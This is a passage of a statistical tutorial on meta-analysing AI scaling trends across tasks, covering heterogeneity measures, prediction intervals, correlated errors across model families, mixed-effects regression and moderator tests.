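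Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, showed the effect with 70 trials of clot-dissolving treatment for heart attacks. They simulated new sets of trials with the same average effect and the same τ² but increasingly large samples. When the trials were 64 times as large, I² rose from 18.6% to 96.0%. The estimates of τ² varied between 0.008 and 0.028, and they attributed this variation to chance.

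AI benchmarks can have thousands of questions, so a high I² is likely even when slopes differ little in practical terms. Medical surveys of how common a disease is also estimate proportions from large samples. *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2025) cites a median I² of 96.9% across 134 meta-analyses of such surveys. The median for randomised trials with yes-or-no outcomes was 22%.

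Fixed thresholds for I² are of little use for scaling results. Deeks and colleagues give a rough guide in which 75% to 100% means "considerable heterogeneity", but they wrote it for randomised trials. *Location-scale Meta-analysis and Meta-regression as a Tool to Capture Large-scale Changes* (Nakagawa, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) reports that values above 90% are common in ecology. Higgins and López-López advise against using thresholds to classify sets of results or to decide how to combine them.

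The choice of standard error can change τ and I² a great deal. For Gemma 3's responses to harmful prompts, the standard error of the slope was 0.18 when it included the scatter of the AI models around the line and 0.08 when it left that scatter out. Suppose several tasks all have a standard error of 0.18 and their estimated slopes have a variance of 0.05. Then τ² is 0.05 − 0.18², or 0.018, which gives a τ of 0.13 and an I² of 35%. Using 0.08 instead would raise τ to 0.21 and I² to 87%, because the calculation would treat scatter around the lines as a difference between tasks.

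Analysts should also say which formula they used for I², because the choice can change the result. Higgins and López-López calculated I² for 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine using different estimates of τ² and different definitions of a typical standard error, and the results ranged from 47.4% to 94.2%. The eight-task example is less sensitive to the choice, and its I² is 90% with the REML estimate of τ².

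### The same I² for very different trends

Adding a constant to every slope leaves I² unchanged, as does dividing every slope and standard error by ten. The table applies these changes to the eight tasks.

| Set of tasks | Range of slopes | Standard errors | τ | I² | Tasks with a negative slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | −0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 or 0.20 | 0.42 | 91% | 3 |
| 1 added to every slope | 0.50 to 1.60 | 0.10 or 0.20 | 0.42 | 91% | 0 |
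| Slopes and standard errors divided by ten, then 0.30 added to every slope | 0.25 to 0.36 | 0.01 or 0.02 | 0.04 | 91% | 0 |

In the second set, every task improves, but some improve much faster than others. In the third, the tasks improve at almost the same rate. If accuracy starts at 50%, a tenfold increase in parameters raises it to between 56% and 59% on all eight tasks. A developer would treat these three sets very differently, but I² is the same for all three.

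A published example resembles the second set. Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis*, studied dysarthria, a group of speech disorders caused by neurological damage. They measured how distinctly an AI model of speech represented different kinds of sound, correlated this with the severity of each speaker's disorder, and pooled the correlations from eight collections of recordings. I² was between 87% and 92% for the five consonant features, much as in the eight-task example, yet the correlations were negative in every collection. They were much stronger in some collections than in others, at around −0.9 in a Mandarin collection and between about −0.3 and −0.5 in a Dutch one.

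### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval expresses τ in a form that is easier to use. It estimates the range in which the true slope of a new, comparable task will lie. The version that Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed in 2009 is

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where μ is the pooled slope, SE is its standard error and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. The formula adds the two variances because a new task's true slope differs from the mean, and the estimate of the mean is itself uncertain. For the eight tasks, the square root is √(0.180 + 0.025) = 0.453 and t is 2.45, so the 95% prediction interval runs from −1.00 to 1.22.

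The confidence interval for the mean, with the Hartung–Knapp correction, was −0.24 to 0.47. If accuracy starts at 50%, this corresponds to an average trend that brings it to between 44% and 62% after a tenfold increase in parameters. For a single new task, the prediction interval corresponds to between 27% and 77%, which rules out very little when extrapolating from these tasks to another. The estimated slope on a new task would vary even more, since it would include its own chance error.

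Testing more tasks narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 100 tasks and the same mean, spread and mixture of standard errors, the confidence interval would be about 0.02 to 0.20, and the prediction interval about −0.74 to 0.96. The average improvement would then be clear, but many tasks would still get worse.

Medical results can show the same contrast. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* reanalysed 22 trials of exercise programmes for people with heart failure. Quality of life improved by an average of 7.4 points on a 105-point questionnaire, with a confidence interval from 4.5 to 10.3, but the prediction interval ran from an improvement of 20.0 points to a worsening of 5.2.

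Analysts disagree about the multiplier t. Deeks and colleagues now use k − 1 degrees of freedom, as does *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, partly because the prediction interval then equals the confidence interval when τ² is zero. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, find no convincing theoretical basis for k − 2. They also show that defaults differ between software packages, some of which use the normal distribution.

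| Multiplier | Value for eight tasks | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| t with k − 2 degrees of freedom | 2.45 | −1.00 to 1.22 |
| t with k − 1 degrees of freedom | 2.36 | −0.96 to 1.18 |
| Normal distribution | 1.96 | −0.78 to 1.00 |

The choice between k − 2 and k − 1 degrees of freedom matters little for eight tasks, but for three tasks the multipliers would be 12.71 and 4.30.

Mátrai and colleagues point out that a 95% prediction interval contains 95% of true effects only on average, over many repetitions of the whole meta-analysis. In their simulations with few studies, most intervals contained nearly all of the true effects, but some contained far fewer than 95%, and nobody can tell from a single interval which kind it is.

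### The share of tasks that get worse

The same estimates give the expected share of comparable tasks whose true slope is negative. If the true slopes follow a normal distribution, the share is

Φ(−μ / τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the eight tasks, −0.113/0.424 is −0.27, and the share is about 40%. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* recommends using the t-distribution behind the prediction interval instead, so that the two results are consistent. This gives 41%.

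An analyst can also ignore trends too small to matter. A slope of −0.2 lowers accuracy from 50% to 45%. If the analyst decides in advance that smaller slopes in either direction are unimportant, the normal distribution implies that 23% of comparable tasks get noticeably worse, 42% get noticeably better and 35% change little.

The estimate of 40% is close to the raw count of three tasks in eight, or 37.5%, but the raw count includes negative estimates that are due to chance. If every task in a large collection had a true slope of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.20, about 31% of the estimated slopes would be negative, although no task truly got worse. The estimates of τ and of the share of tasks with negative true slopes would both be close to zero. The two figures are close in the eight-task example because most of the variation there is real.

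In this example, the estimated share is no more precise than the count. The 95% interval for three in eight is 14% to 69%. The estimated share changes from 72% to 14% as the mean moves from one end of its confidence interval to the other, with τ fixed. Reporting "about 40%" without such a range greatly overstates the precision of the estimate.

### When the slopes form two clusters

The share also depends on assuming a bell curve. Mátrai and colleagues note that the usual justification requires the unexplained differences to be the sum of many independent factors. That seems doubtful for scaling tasks if a single feature, such as a misleading cue, can reverse a trend. Of the eight invented tasks, the three with a cue have negative slopes and the other five have positive ones.

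The table compares four distributions of true slopes that all have a mean of 0.11 and a τ of 0.42. A slope of −1 lowers accuracy from 50% to 27%.

| Distribution of true slopes | Below zero | Below −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 40% | 0.4% |
| Three in eight around −0.36, the rest around 0.39 | 38% | under 0.1% |
| One in ten around −1.13, the rest around 0.25 | 11% | 9% |
| One in ten around 1.35, the rest around −0.03 | 55% | 0% |

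The slopes within each cluster have a standard deviation of 0.22 in the second row and 0.10 in the last two. The second row resembles the eight tasks, and its bell curve gives nearly the right share of negative slopes. But that overall share would mislead anyone who knew which cluster a new task belonged to, because about 95% of slopes are negative in one cluster and about 4% in the other. In the third row, the bell curve overstates how many tasks get worse and greatly understates how many get much worse, which is the more serious error for someone worried about rare but severe failures.

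Eight slopes are too few to show the shape of their distribution. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* calls tests of normality uninformative here and describes a simpler check from the statistician Michael Borenstein. If a prediction interval includes both benefit and harm, some individual studies should show clear evidence of each. The eight tasks pass this check because A, B and C clearly improve and G and H clearly get worse. However, slopes that fell into two clusters would also pass, so the check doesn't show that the slopes are normally distributed.

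Another approach doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of slopes. The analyst moves each estimated slope towards the mean, moving imprecise ones further, until the spread of the slopes roughly matches τ, and then counts how many are negative. Mátrai and colleagues include a prediction interval based on this idea in their comparison. For the eight tasks, the adjusted count is still three. With only eight tasks, the share of negative slopes can change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points, so the method is better suited to collections of several dozen.

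### How uncertain the spread is

Estimates of τ from a few tasks are very imprecise. The Q-profile method, which Deeks and colleagues describe as an option in Cochrane's software, gives a confidence interval for τ². It recalculates Q with random-effects weights for different values of τ² and keeps the values for which Q is not surprisingly high or low. For eight tasks, the limits for Q are 1.69 and 16.01, which cut off 2.5% at each end of a chi-squared distribution with 7 degrees of freedom. The resulting 95% interval for τ² runs from 0.058 to 0.71.

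| Quantity | At the lower limit of τ² | Estimate | At the upper limit of τ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| I² | 77% | 91% | 98% |
| Prediction interval | −0.50 to 0.77 | −1.00 to 1.22 | −2.09 to 2.30 |
| Share of true slopes below zero | 29% | 40% | 45% |

The data leave little doubt that the tasks differ, but the spread, τ, could be half or twice the estimate. I² looks more precisely estimated than τ only because it cannot exceed 100%. More questions per task would hardly narrow the interval for τ, because even with all eight true slopes known exactly, it would run from 0.66 to 2.04 times the estimate. With exact slopes for 50 tasks, it would run from 0.84 to 1.25 times.

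When heterogeneity is less extreme, I² can be just as unreliable. *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals* warns that I² may be particularly unreliable with fewer than about ten trials, and *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* notes that most medical meta-analyses have fewer. An I² of 0% from five tasks is therefore poor evidence that the tasks share one slope.

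Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* suggests that five are enough only if the question is narrow and the studies are fairly large and similar, and that at least ten are preferable for broad questions. Scaling across mixed tasks is a broad question, so ten is the more sensible minimum, and eight tasks are too few to meet it.

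### What to report, and how to read a forest plot

A useful report gives the pooled slope with its confidence interval, τ with its interval, and the prediction interval with the multiplier used. If some slopes are positive and others negative, it should also give the estimated share of negative slopes and the distribution shape assumed in estimating it. I² is optional. Higgins and López-López recommend reporting it with a confidence interval or the p-value from Q, and using τ to describe the actual amount of variation. If there is room for only two results, the pooled slope and the prediction interval are the best ones to include.

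A forest plot shows all the tasks on one chart, with a mark at each task's estimated slope and a horizontal line for its confidence interval. In most software, the mark is a square whose area represents the task's weight, and a diamond at the bottom represents the pooled slope. This rough version shows the eight tasks, with # for the pooled slope and dots for the prediction interval.

```
            -1        0         1
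A                     |   --o--
B                     |  --o--
C                     | --o--
D                    -|--o----
E                  ---|o----
F               ----o-|--
G               --o-- |
H            ----o----|
Mean                --|#----
Prediction  ..........|............
```

Readers first need to check which side of zero means improvement, because some plots put losses or error rates on the horizontal axis. After that, comparing the tasks' lines with each other is more informative than comparing them with zero. The lines for A and G are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference between those tasks. The lines for D, E and F all cross zero, but counting such lines is vote counting by significance again.

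The interval for the mean also crosses zero, although the plot shows clear trends in both directions. Only task E has an estimated slope near the pooled value, so the average describes hardly any of the tasks. Sorting the tasks by slope and marking those with a misleading cue make the gaps between the tasks and the average easier to see.

Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012) observe in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses* that forest plots usually look the same for common-effect and random-effects analyses, with nothing to show the variation between studies. They propose also drawing the prediction interval. This is particularly helpful when there are many tasks, because the diamond may then be narrow and lie entirely on the side of improvement while the prediction interval still extends far below zero.

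## Results that share the same AI models

The calculations on the eight invented tasks have so far treated the errors in the slopes as independent. This is rarely realistic, because researchers usually test the same AI models on every task.

### One bad training run in every slope

Suppose a model family has the same four sizes as Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and an unlucky training run lowers the largest model's log-odds by 0.5 on every task. In a least-squares line through these four sizes, an error in the largest model's result changes the slope by 0.57 times that error. The slope for every task is therefore about 0.28 too low, and so is the average slope, however many tasks the researcher tests.

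Usually the errors are only partly shared. Let v be the error variance of each of k slopes, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors on any two tasks. The variance of the sum of the slopes consists of k variances, each equal to v, and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

v(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With v = 0.04, k = 8 and ρ = 0.5, the average slope has a variance of 0.0225 and a standard error of 0.15. Assuming independence would give a standard error of 0.07. The eight slopes provide about as much information about the average as 1.8 independent slopes would, and adding tasks barely reduces the standard error. The table gives the standard error of the average for v = 0.04, ignoring any differences between the true slopes.

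| Correlation between errors | 8 tasks | 50 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Shared errors also make the tasks look more alike than they are. The shared part of the error, with variance ρv, moves all the slopes up or down together without adding to their spread. The observed variance of the slopes therefore averages τ² + (1 − ρ)v. An analyst who assumes independence subtracts all of v and gets τ² − ρv on average. If the true τ is 0.20 and the other values are as before, the estimate of τ² will average about 0.02 instead of 0.04, which corresponds to a τ of 0.14. The Hartung–Knapp correction doesn't solve the problem, because it adjusts the standard error according to the observed spread, which the shared error doesn't affect.

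How much this matters depends on how different the tasks are. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the pooled slope on the eight invented tasks would rise from 0.16 to 0.19, and the estimate of τ from 0.42 to 0.43. These changes are small because the true slopes differ so much that chance error is a small part of the uncertainty. But for someone interested only in those eight tasks, the relevant standard error is that of the equal-weight average, which would nearly double, from 0.06 to 0.11.

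The value of 0.5 for ρ is invented, and ρ is hard to estimate from real data. If one AI model lies above the line on most tasks, the errors are probably correlated. But a family with four sizes gives only two degrees of freedom for judging this, however many tasks there are. Repeating the analysis with several plausible values of ρ reflects this uncertainty better than relying on one estimate.

Shared errors cancel when an analyst compares two tasks. The variance of the difference between two slopes is 2v(1 − ρ), so a correlation of ρ = 0.5 reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.28 to 0.20. Testing the same AI models on every task is therefore a good design for finding which tasks get worse, but a poor one for estimating the average trend.

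### Families, checkpoints and reworded questions

AI models in one family share training data, methods and often mistakes, so five models of different sizes from one developer provide less evidence about scaling in general than five from different developers would. The problem is worse on public leaderboards. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and warned of "pseudo-replication", because many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture and traced them to only six that developers had trained from scratch.

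Checkpoints are even more closely related because they are copies of the same AI model saved at different points in training, as in Michaelov and Bergen's study of Pythia. Pairwise comparisons can also produce several results from the same models, as with Saxena and colleagues' overlapping pairs of InternVL versions.

Several slopes can also come from one task. A researcher who tries three prompts, each with two scoring methods, gets six slopes from the same questions and the same AI models. Entering all six in a pooled analysis counts that task six times. Averaging them first is usually enough, unless the researcher wants to study the difference between prompts.

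Questions within a task may also be related, for example when several refer to the same passage or are rewordings of the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all versions of a question together when it resamples questions to estimate uncertainty. It also cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluation methods give standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

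### One average per family

The simplest remedy is to fit a slope for each task within each family, average the slopes within each family, and treat each family's average as one independent result. Suppose three families have average slopes of 0.30, 0.15 and −0.05. Their mean is 0.13, and with only two degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.30 to 0.57. The interval is wide because it reflects everything that differs between families, including luck in training.

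This method assumes that the families are independent and were all tested on the same tasks. If one developer reported only the tasks on which its AI models improved, that family's average would be misleading. The method also discards the differences between tasks, so the interval applies only to the tasks in the set. With only one family, it gives no interval, because one family can't show how much families vary.

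*Sloth* (2024), which presents a method for predicting benchmark scores across families of AI models, quotes an earlier complaint that analysts often fit scaling trends to only three to five models from a single family, because each family has its own coefficients.

### Three-level models

A three-level model keeps the individual slopes and divides their variation between two sources:

yᵢⱼ = μ + ξⱼ + ζᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

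Here yᵢⱼ is the estimated slope on task i in family j, and μ is the overall mean. The term ξⱼ is the family's deviation from that mean, ζᵢⱼ is task i's further deviation within the family, and eᵢⱼ is chance error. If a badly trained large version lowers all of a family's slopes, most of the effect goes into ξⱼ. The standard error of μ then depends mainly on the number of families.

Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, used this structure for 195 accuracy scores from 20 studies that classified the sentiment of Twitter posts. Each study contributed 2 to 39 scores. The average accuracy was 80% (confidence interval 75% to 85%). About 71% of the variation beyond chance error was between studies and 29% was within them, so the 195 scores were far from independent.

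The three-level model assumes that every slope belongs to one group and that the groups have nothing else in common. Scaling data break this assumption when several model families are tested on the same tasks. Memo Trap, for example, produced inverse scaling in nearly every series, but the equation above treats those declines as unrelated. The analyst can add a term for each task, which makes tasks and families crossed, meaning that every task can appear in every family. Even then, with only three or four families, an estimate of how much they differ will be unreliable.

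### Cluster-robust standard errors

Another approach leaves the average alone and corrects only its standard error. The analyst sorts the N slopes into clusters, such as families, and adds up the deviations from the mean within each cluster. For a simple average, the estimated variance is

Σⱼ (Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − ȳ))² / N²

When the deviations in a cluster have the same sign, their sum is large, and squaring it makes the standard error larger. When the deviations are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the standard error is close to the ordinary one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same calculation for benchmark questions that come in groups, and describes it as a "sliding scale" between treating each group as one observation and treating every question as independent.

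This method is useful because the analyst doesn't need to know ρ or describe how the errors arise. But it requires many independent clusters and fails with only one. If every slope comes from the same family, the deviations in that single cluster add up to zero, which makes the standard error zero. Clustering by task instead would account for several prompts per task but ignore the shared AI models.

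*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines a three-level model with cluster-robust standard errors. It is a meta-analysis of studies of people working with generative AI, in which AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the results. The run of 26 October 2026 included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. One experiment can supply several effect sizes, because it may compare several treatments with one control group or measure performance in more than one way. The meta-analysis therefore nests effect sizes within experiments, clusters the standard errors by experiment, and bases the degrees of freedom on the number of experiments.

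| Comparison | Effect sizes | Experiments | Mean difference in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI versus people alone | 1,955 | 451 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| People with AI versus the better of the two alone | 171 | 54 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

People did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The second result comes from 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, so treating the effect sizes as independent would have exaggerated the evidence.

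Clustering results by experiment makes sense for a question about people, since each experiment had its own participants, but it works less well for a question about AI. If dozens of experiments used the same version of ChatGPT, for example, its strengths and weaknesses would affect all of them, and clustering by experiment would not account for this. Clustering by paper, which Vaccaro and colleagues report as a check, has the same limitation.

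### A single regression on every answer

An analyst who has every AI model's answer to every question can skip the separate slopes and fit one mixed-effects logistic regression. If p is the probability that AI model m, from family j, correctly answers question i of task t, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + βxₘ + aₜ + bₜxₘ + cⱼ + dⱼxₘ + gₘ + hₘₜ + vᵢ

Here xₘ is the AI model's size on a log₁₀ scale, minus the average size. The terms α and β are single numbers. The other terms vary between groups and follow normal distributions with mean zero. The regression estimates the variances of these distributions.

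| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Log-odds of a correct answer for a typical AI model of average size on a typical question |
| β | Average slope across tasks and families |
| aₜ | How easy task t is |
| bₜ | Difference between task t's slope and the average; its standard deviation is τ |
| cⱼ | How good family j is at the average size |
| dⱼ | Difference between family j's slope and the average |
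| gₘ | How far AI model m lies from its family's line on all tasks |
| hₘₜ | How far AI model m departs further from the line on task t |
| vᵢ | How easy question i is compared with the rest of its task |

The last three terms account for most of the dependence. If the analyst leaves out gₘ, thousands of wrong answers from one badly trained AI model count as thousands of independent pieces of evidence for a lower slope. Leaving out hₘₜ ignores the scatter of the AI models around each task's line. That scatter more than doubled the standard error for Gemma 3's responses to harmful prompts.

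All the AI models answer the same questions, some of which are hard for all of them, and the term vᵢ accounts for this. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that when questions come in groups, a term for the group can't replace the term for the question, because most of the gain in precision comes from comparing AI models on identical questions.

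This regression needs no correction for scores of 0% or 100%, and it gives long tasks more weight only where their extra questions add information. It still assumes that trends are straight lines in log-odds, and it doesn't account for guessing unless the analyst adds that to the model. It also needs enough families and AI models to estimate the variances. With three families, the estimated variance of dⱼ can easily be zero by chance, and the interval for β will then be much too narrow.

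Slopes from this regression also differ in meaning from slopes fitted to each task's accuracy. They describe the change in log-odds on a given question, which is steeper than the change in the log-odds of average accuracy when questions vary in difficulty. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of flattery by AI models that read images, differences between test items accounted for about 45% of the variation on the log-odds scale. With that much variation, a standard approximation puts the question-level slope at about 1.4 times the slope from task accuracies, so 0.70 from the regression would correspond to about 0.50 from task accuracies. An analyst should convert one kind of slope to the other before combining them.

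### Two multilingual studies

Recent studies of AI models in many languages use regressions of this type but leave out different terms. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on exam questions in 91 languages and on English translations of the same questions. To test whether the gap between English and the original language is smaller for larger AI models, they used only questions whose answers don't depend on the region. Their regression gives each family its own intercept and slope, and each language and question its own intercept. They explain that the intervals would be too narrow without these terms. Larger AI models were more accurate, but there was no reliable evidence that the gap narrowed.

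Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, 2026) studied 30,000 arithmetic word problems in 15 languages. Their analysis included terms for the model family, the AI model, the language, the problem template and each combination of AI model and language, partly so that a family with many versions would not count as many independent observations. Accuracy rose steeply with model size, and the gap between languages with a lot of online text and those with little narrowed. Romanou and colleagues measured a different gap.

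Neither regression accounts for every source of dependence. Romanou and colleagues include no term for the individual AI model, so a model that departs from its family's line can have too much influence. Enevoldsen and colleagues include that term but assume that all families improve with size at the same rate. If the rates differ, the interval for the effect of size is probably too narrow.

### When the sign depends on the grouping

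The choice of terms in a meta-analysis model can also reverse a trend. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from eight studies in which AI models marked schoolchildren's short answers to ten exam questions. Each result is the agreement between an AI model and human markers on one question, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more. The main analysis has crossed effects for the studies, AI models and training approaches, and lets each effect vary by exam question.

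The clearest results were for question type and AI model type. Agreement was about 0.21 lower on reading questions than on science questions (interval 0.03 to 0.37). AI models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT, scored about 0.37 lower than those that read the whole text at once (interval 0.14 to 0.58).

The estimated effect of size depended on how the analysis grouped the results.

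| Analysis | Effect of log size on agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for question and for each combination of AI model, training and study | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.02 |
| Separate terms for question, AI model, training and study | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.07 |
| Question-specific effects of AI model, training and study | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

A likely reason is that researchers used large and small AI models differently. One study supplied 360 of the results, all from large AI models that received instructions but no further training for the task, and its median agreement was 0.45. Another supplied 120 results from the much smaller BERT, which the researchers had trained on the task, and its median was 0.69. Comparing results across these studies makes large AI models look worse. With separate terms for the study and the training approach, the analysis relies more on comparisons between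 AI models that researchers used in similar ways.

The positive estimate is also uncertain. When Hardy removed two studies with questionable data, leaving 490 results, the effect of size was zero or slightly negative in every analysis that included it. Hardy advises readers to consider only the direction of the coefficients, not their magnitude, but for size even the direction is uncertain. The 890 results can't settle it because they come from only eight studies and a handful of training approaches.

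### Why more tasks cannot replace more families

The uncertainty in an average slope has a separate part for each thing that varies. Suppose J families each take the same k tasks. Let φ be the standard deviation of the families' average slopes, and let ψ be the standard deviation of what remains in each combination of family and task, including chance error. The variance of the overall mean is

φ² / J + τ² / k + ψ² / (Jk)

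More questions reduce only the chance error within ψ. More tasks reduce the second and third parts but leave φ²/J unchanged. The table gives the standard error when φ and ψ are 0.2 and τ is 0.4.

| Number of families | 8 tasks | 50 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

A researcher with only eight very different tasks still gains more from adding tasks than from adding model families. With 50 tasks and three families, more tasks are nearly useless, and the researcher needs other families.

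Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, proved a similar limit for rankings of AI agents. An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that connects the AI model to its tools, and most benchmarks in their main dataset had results for only two scaffolds. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the underlying AI models' rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their result is about rankings and scaffolds, but the same mathematics applies to slopes and families.

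The leaderboard data behind *AI Cartography* also provide direct evidence that slopes vary with more than the task. The benchmark accounted for 30% of the variation in how scores changed with size, the contributor who submitted the AI model for 17%, and the architecture for 13%. The average slope was only slightly larger than the standard deviation of the slopes. If the slopes were normally distributed, about one in seven would be negative.

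Researchers can afford independent training runs only for small AI models. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how grammatical rules transfer between languages, used 72 separately trained runs and could include a term for each run. Few researchers can train even one AI model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so analyses of large models depend on the model families that developers release.

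Those families may not be independent either. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives each family a hidden effect on all its benchmark results and assumes that different families are independent, as most such methods do. But developers train on much of the same web text, and some build on each other's work. *Independence Tests for Language Models* found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2. Treating the two as separate families because they came from different companies would count some of the same training twice.

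## Finding what separates improving tasks from worsening ones

The average slope of the eight invented tasks is close to zero because five improve with scale and three get worse. The three that get worse all contain a misleading cue. Meta-regression estimates how slopes vary with a recorded property of the tasks, called a moderator. It works well for testing an idea formed before seeing the slopes, but it is much less reliable for finding ideas, because any small set of tasks differs in so many ways that some property will usually correlate with the slopes.

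### Fitting a moderator to the eight tasks

Meta-regression adds the moderator to the random-effects model:

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁zᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if task i has a misleading cue and 0 otherwise. β₀ is the average slope for tasks without a cue, and β₁ is the difference in average slope between tasks with a cue and tasks without one. The last two terms mean the same as before, except that τ², the variance of uᵢ, now covers only the differences between tasks that the moderator does not explain. A moderator can also be a quantity, such as the number of examples in the prompt, and β₁ is then the change in average slope for each extra example.

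With a yes-or-no moderator, the analyst can repeat the DerSimonian–Laird calculation within each group. The common-effect means are 0.457 without the cue and −0.383 with it. Measuring each slope's distance from its own group's mean gives a Q of 7.57, compared with 81.7 when all eight slopes shared one mean. The constant C is 260.7 for the first group and 75.0 for the second, and estimating two means leaves 6 degrees of freedom, so

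τ² = (7.57 − 6) / (260.7 + 75.0) = 0.005

| Quantity | Without the moderator | With the moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 81.7 on 7 degrees of freedom | 7.6 on 6 degrees of freedom |
| τ² | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| τ | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Average slope | 0.11 | 0.45 without the cue, −0.38 with it |

If accuracy starts at 50%, a tenfold increase in parameters takes it to about 61% on a typical task without the cue and 41% on a typical task with it. The difference between the average slopes is −0.83, with a 95% Hartung–Knapp interval from −1.11 to −0.54.

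Analysts often report the share of τ² that a moderator explains, which here is 1 − 0.005/0.180, or 97%. This estimate is imprecise because the Q-profile interval for the remaining τ² runs from 0 to 0.128. The remaining τ could therefore be as high as 0.36, not far below its original value of 0.42. The eight tasks clearly show that the two groups have different averages, but leave open how much tasks within a group differ.

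The test has to compare the groups directly. Cochrane warns against the common shortcut of checking whether the trend is significant in one group but not the other. Suppose one group has an average slope of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, and another has 0.20 with a standard error of 0.15. Only the first slope is significant, but the difference between them is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.18, which is no evidence that the groups differ.

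### Shuffling the labels

The Hartung–Knapp test gives a p-value of about 0.0004 for the cue, but it assumes normally distributed slopes and relies on an estimate of τ² from very little data. A permutation test needs fewer assumptions. If the cue were unrelated to the slopes, the three labels would be equally likely to fall on any of the 56 possible sets of three tasks from the eight. The analyst refits the meta-regression with the labels on each set, keeping every slope with its standard error. The actual labels mark the three lowest slopes and separate the groups better than any of the other 55 arrangements, so the p-value is 1/56, or about 0.018.

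*A Comparison of Procedures to Test for Moderators in Mixed-Effects Meta-Regression Models* uses a slightly different rule. It counts the arrangements that are at least as extreme in the observed direction and doubles the result, which would give 2/56, or 0.036. An analyst should choose one rule in advance. Under either rule, the smallest possible p-value depends on how many tasks have the property. If only one of the eight tasks had a misleading cue, the p-value could not be below 1/8, however steeply performance on that task declined.

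The argument depends on labeling the tasks before looking at their slopes. An analyst could instead pick out F, G and H because they have the lowest slopes, then read the three tasks until a common feature appears, such as mentioning a person by name. This feature would also separate the slopes better than the other 55 arrangements, so the test would again give 1/56. But because the analyst chose the label to match the lowest three slopes, the test would give 1/56 for any eight slopes, even random numbers, so the result is not evidence that the feature matters.

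Trying many properties causes a milder form of the same problem. If an analyst records 20 irrelevant properties, each of which marks three tasks at random, there is a 30% chance that at least one marks exactly the three lowest. The permutation test can allow for this if the analyst listed every property tried. After each shuffle of the slopes, the analyst finds the best separation that any of the 20 properties achieves, then compares the best separation in the real data with these shuffled results. The analyst can't correct for properties considered in passing and never written down.

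Higgins and Thompson recommend running a permutation test before claiming a relationship from a standard meta-regression. They found that the standard method produces far too many false positives when true effects vary, studies are few and candidate moderators are many. Most collections of scaling results meet these conditions. Viechtbauer and his co-authors later compared six kinds of test in simulations with 5 to 80 studies. Only the permutation test and the Hartung–Knapp method kept the false positive rate close to 5% throughout. The modified Hartung–Knapp method was too cautious for testing moderators.

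### Four proposed causes

The best source of candidate moderators is earlier work on why inverse scaling happens. McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for the eleven prize tasks.

They call the first a strong prior. An AI model gets information from both its training text and the prompt, and the two can conflict. In Redefine, the prompt may define π as 462 and then ask for its first digit. The right answer is 4, but a larger AI model has learned the usual value more strongly and is more likely to answer 3. They place Memo Trap, Resisting Correction and Prompt Injection in the same group.

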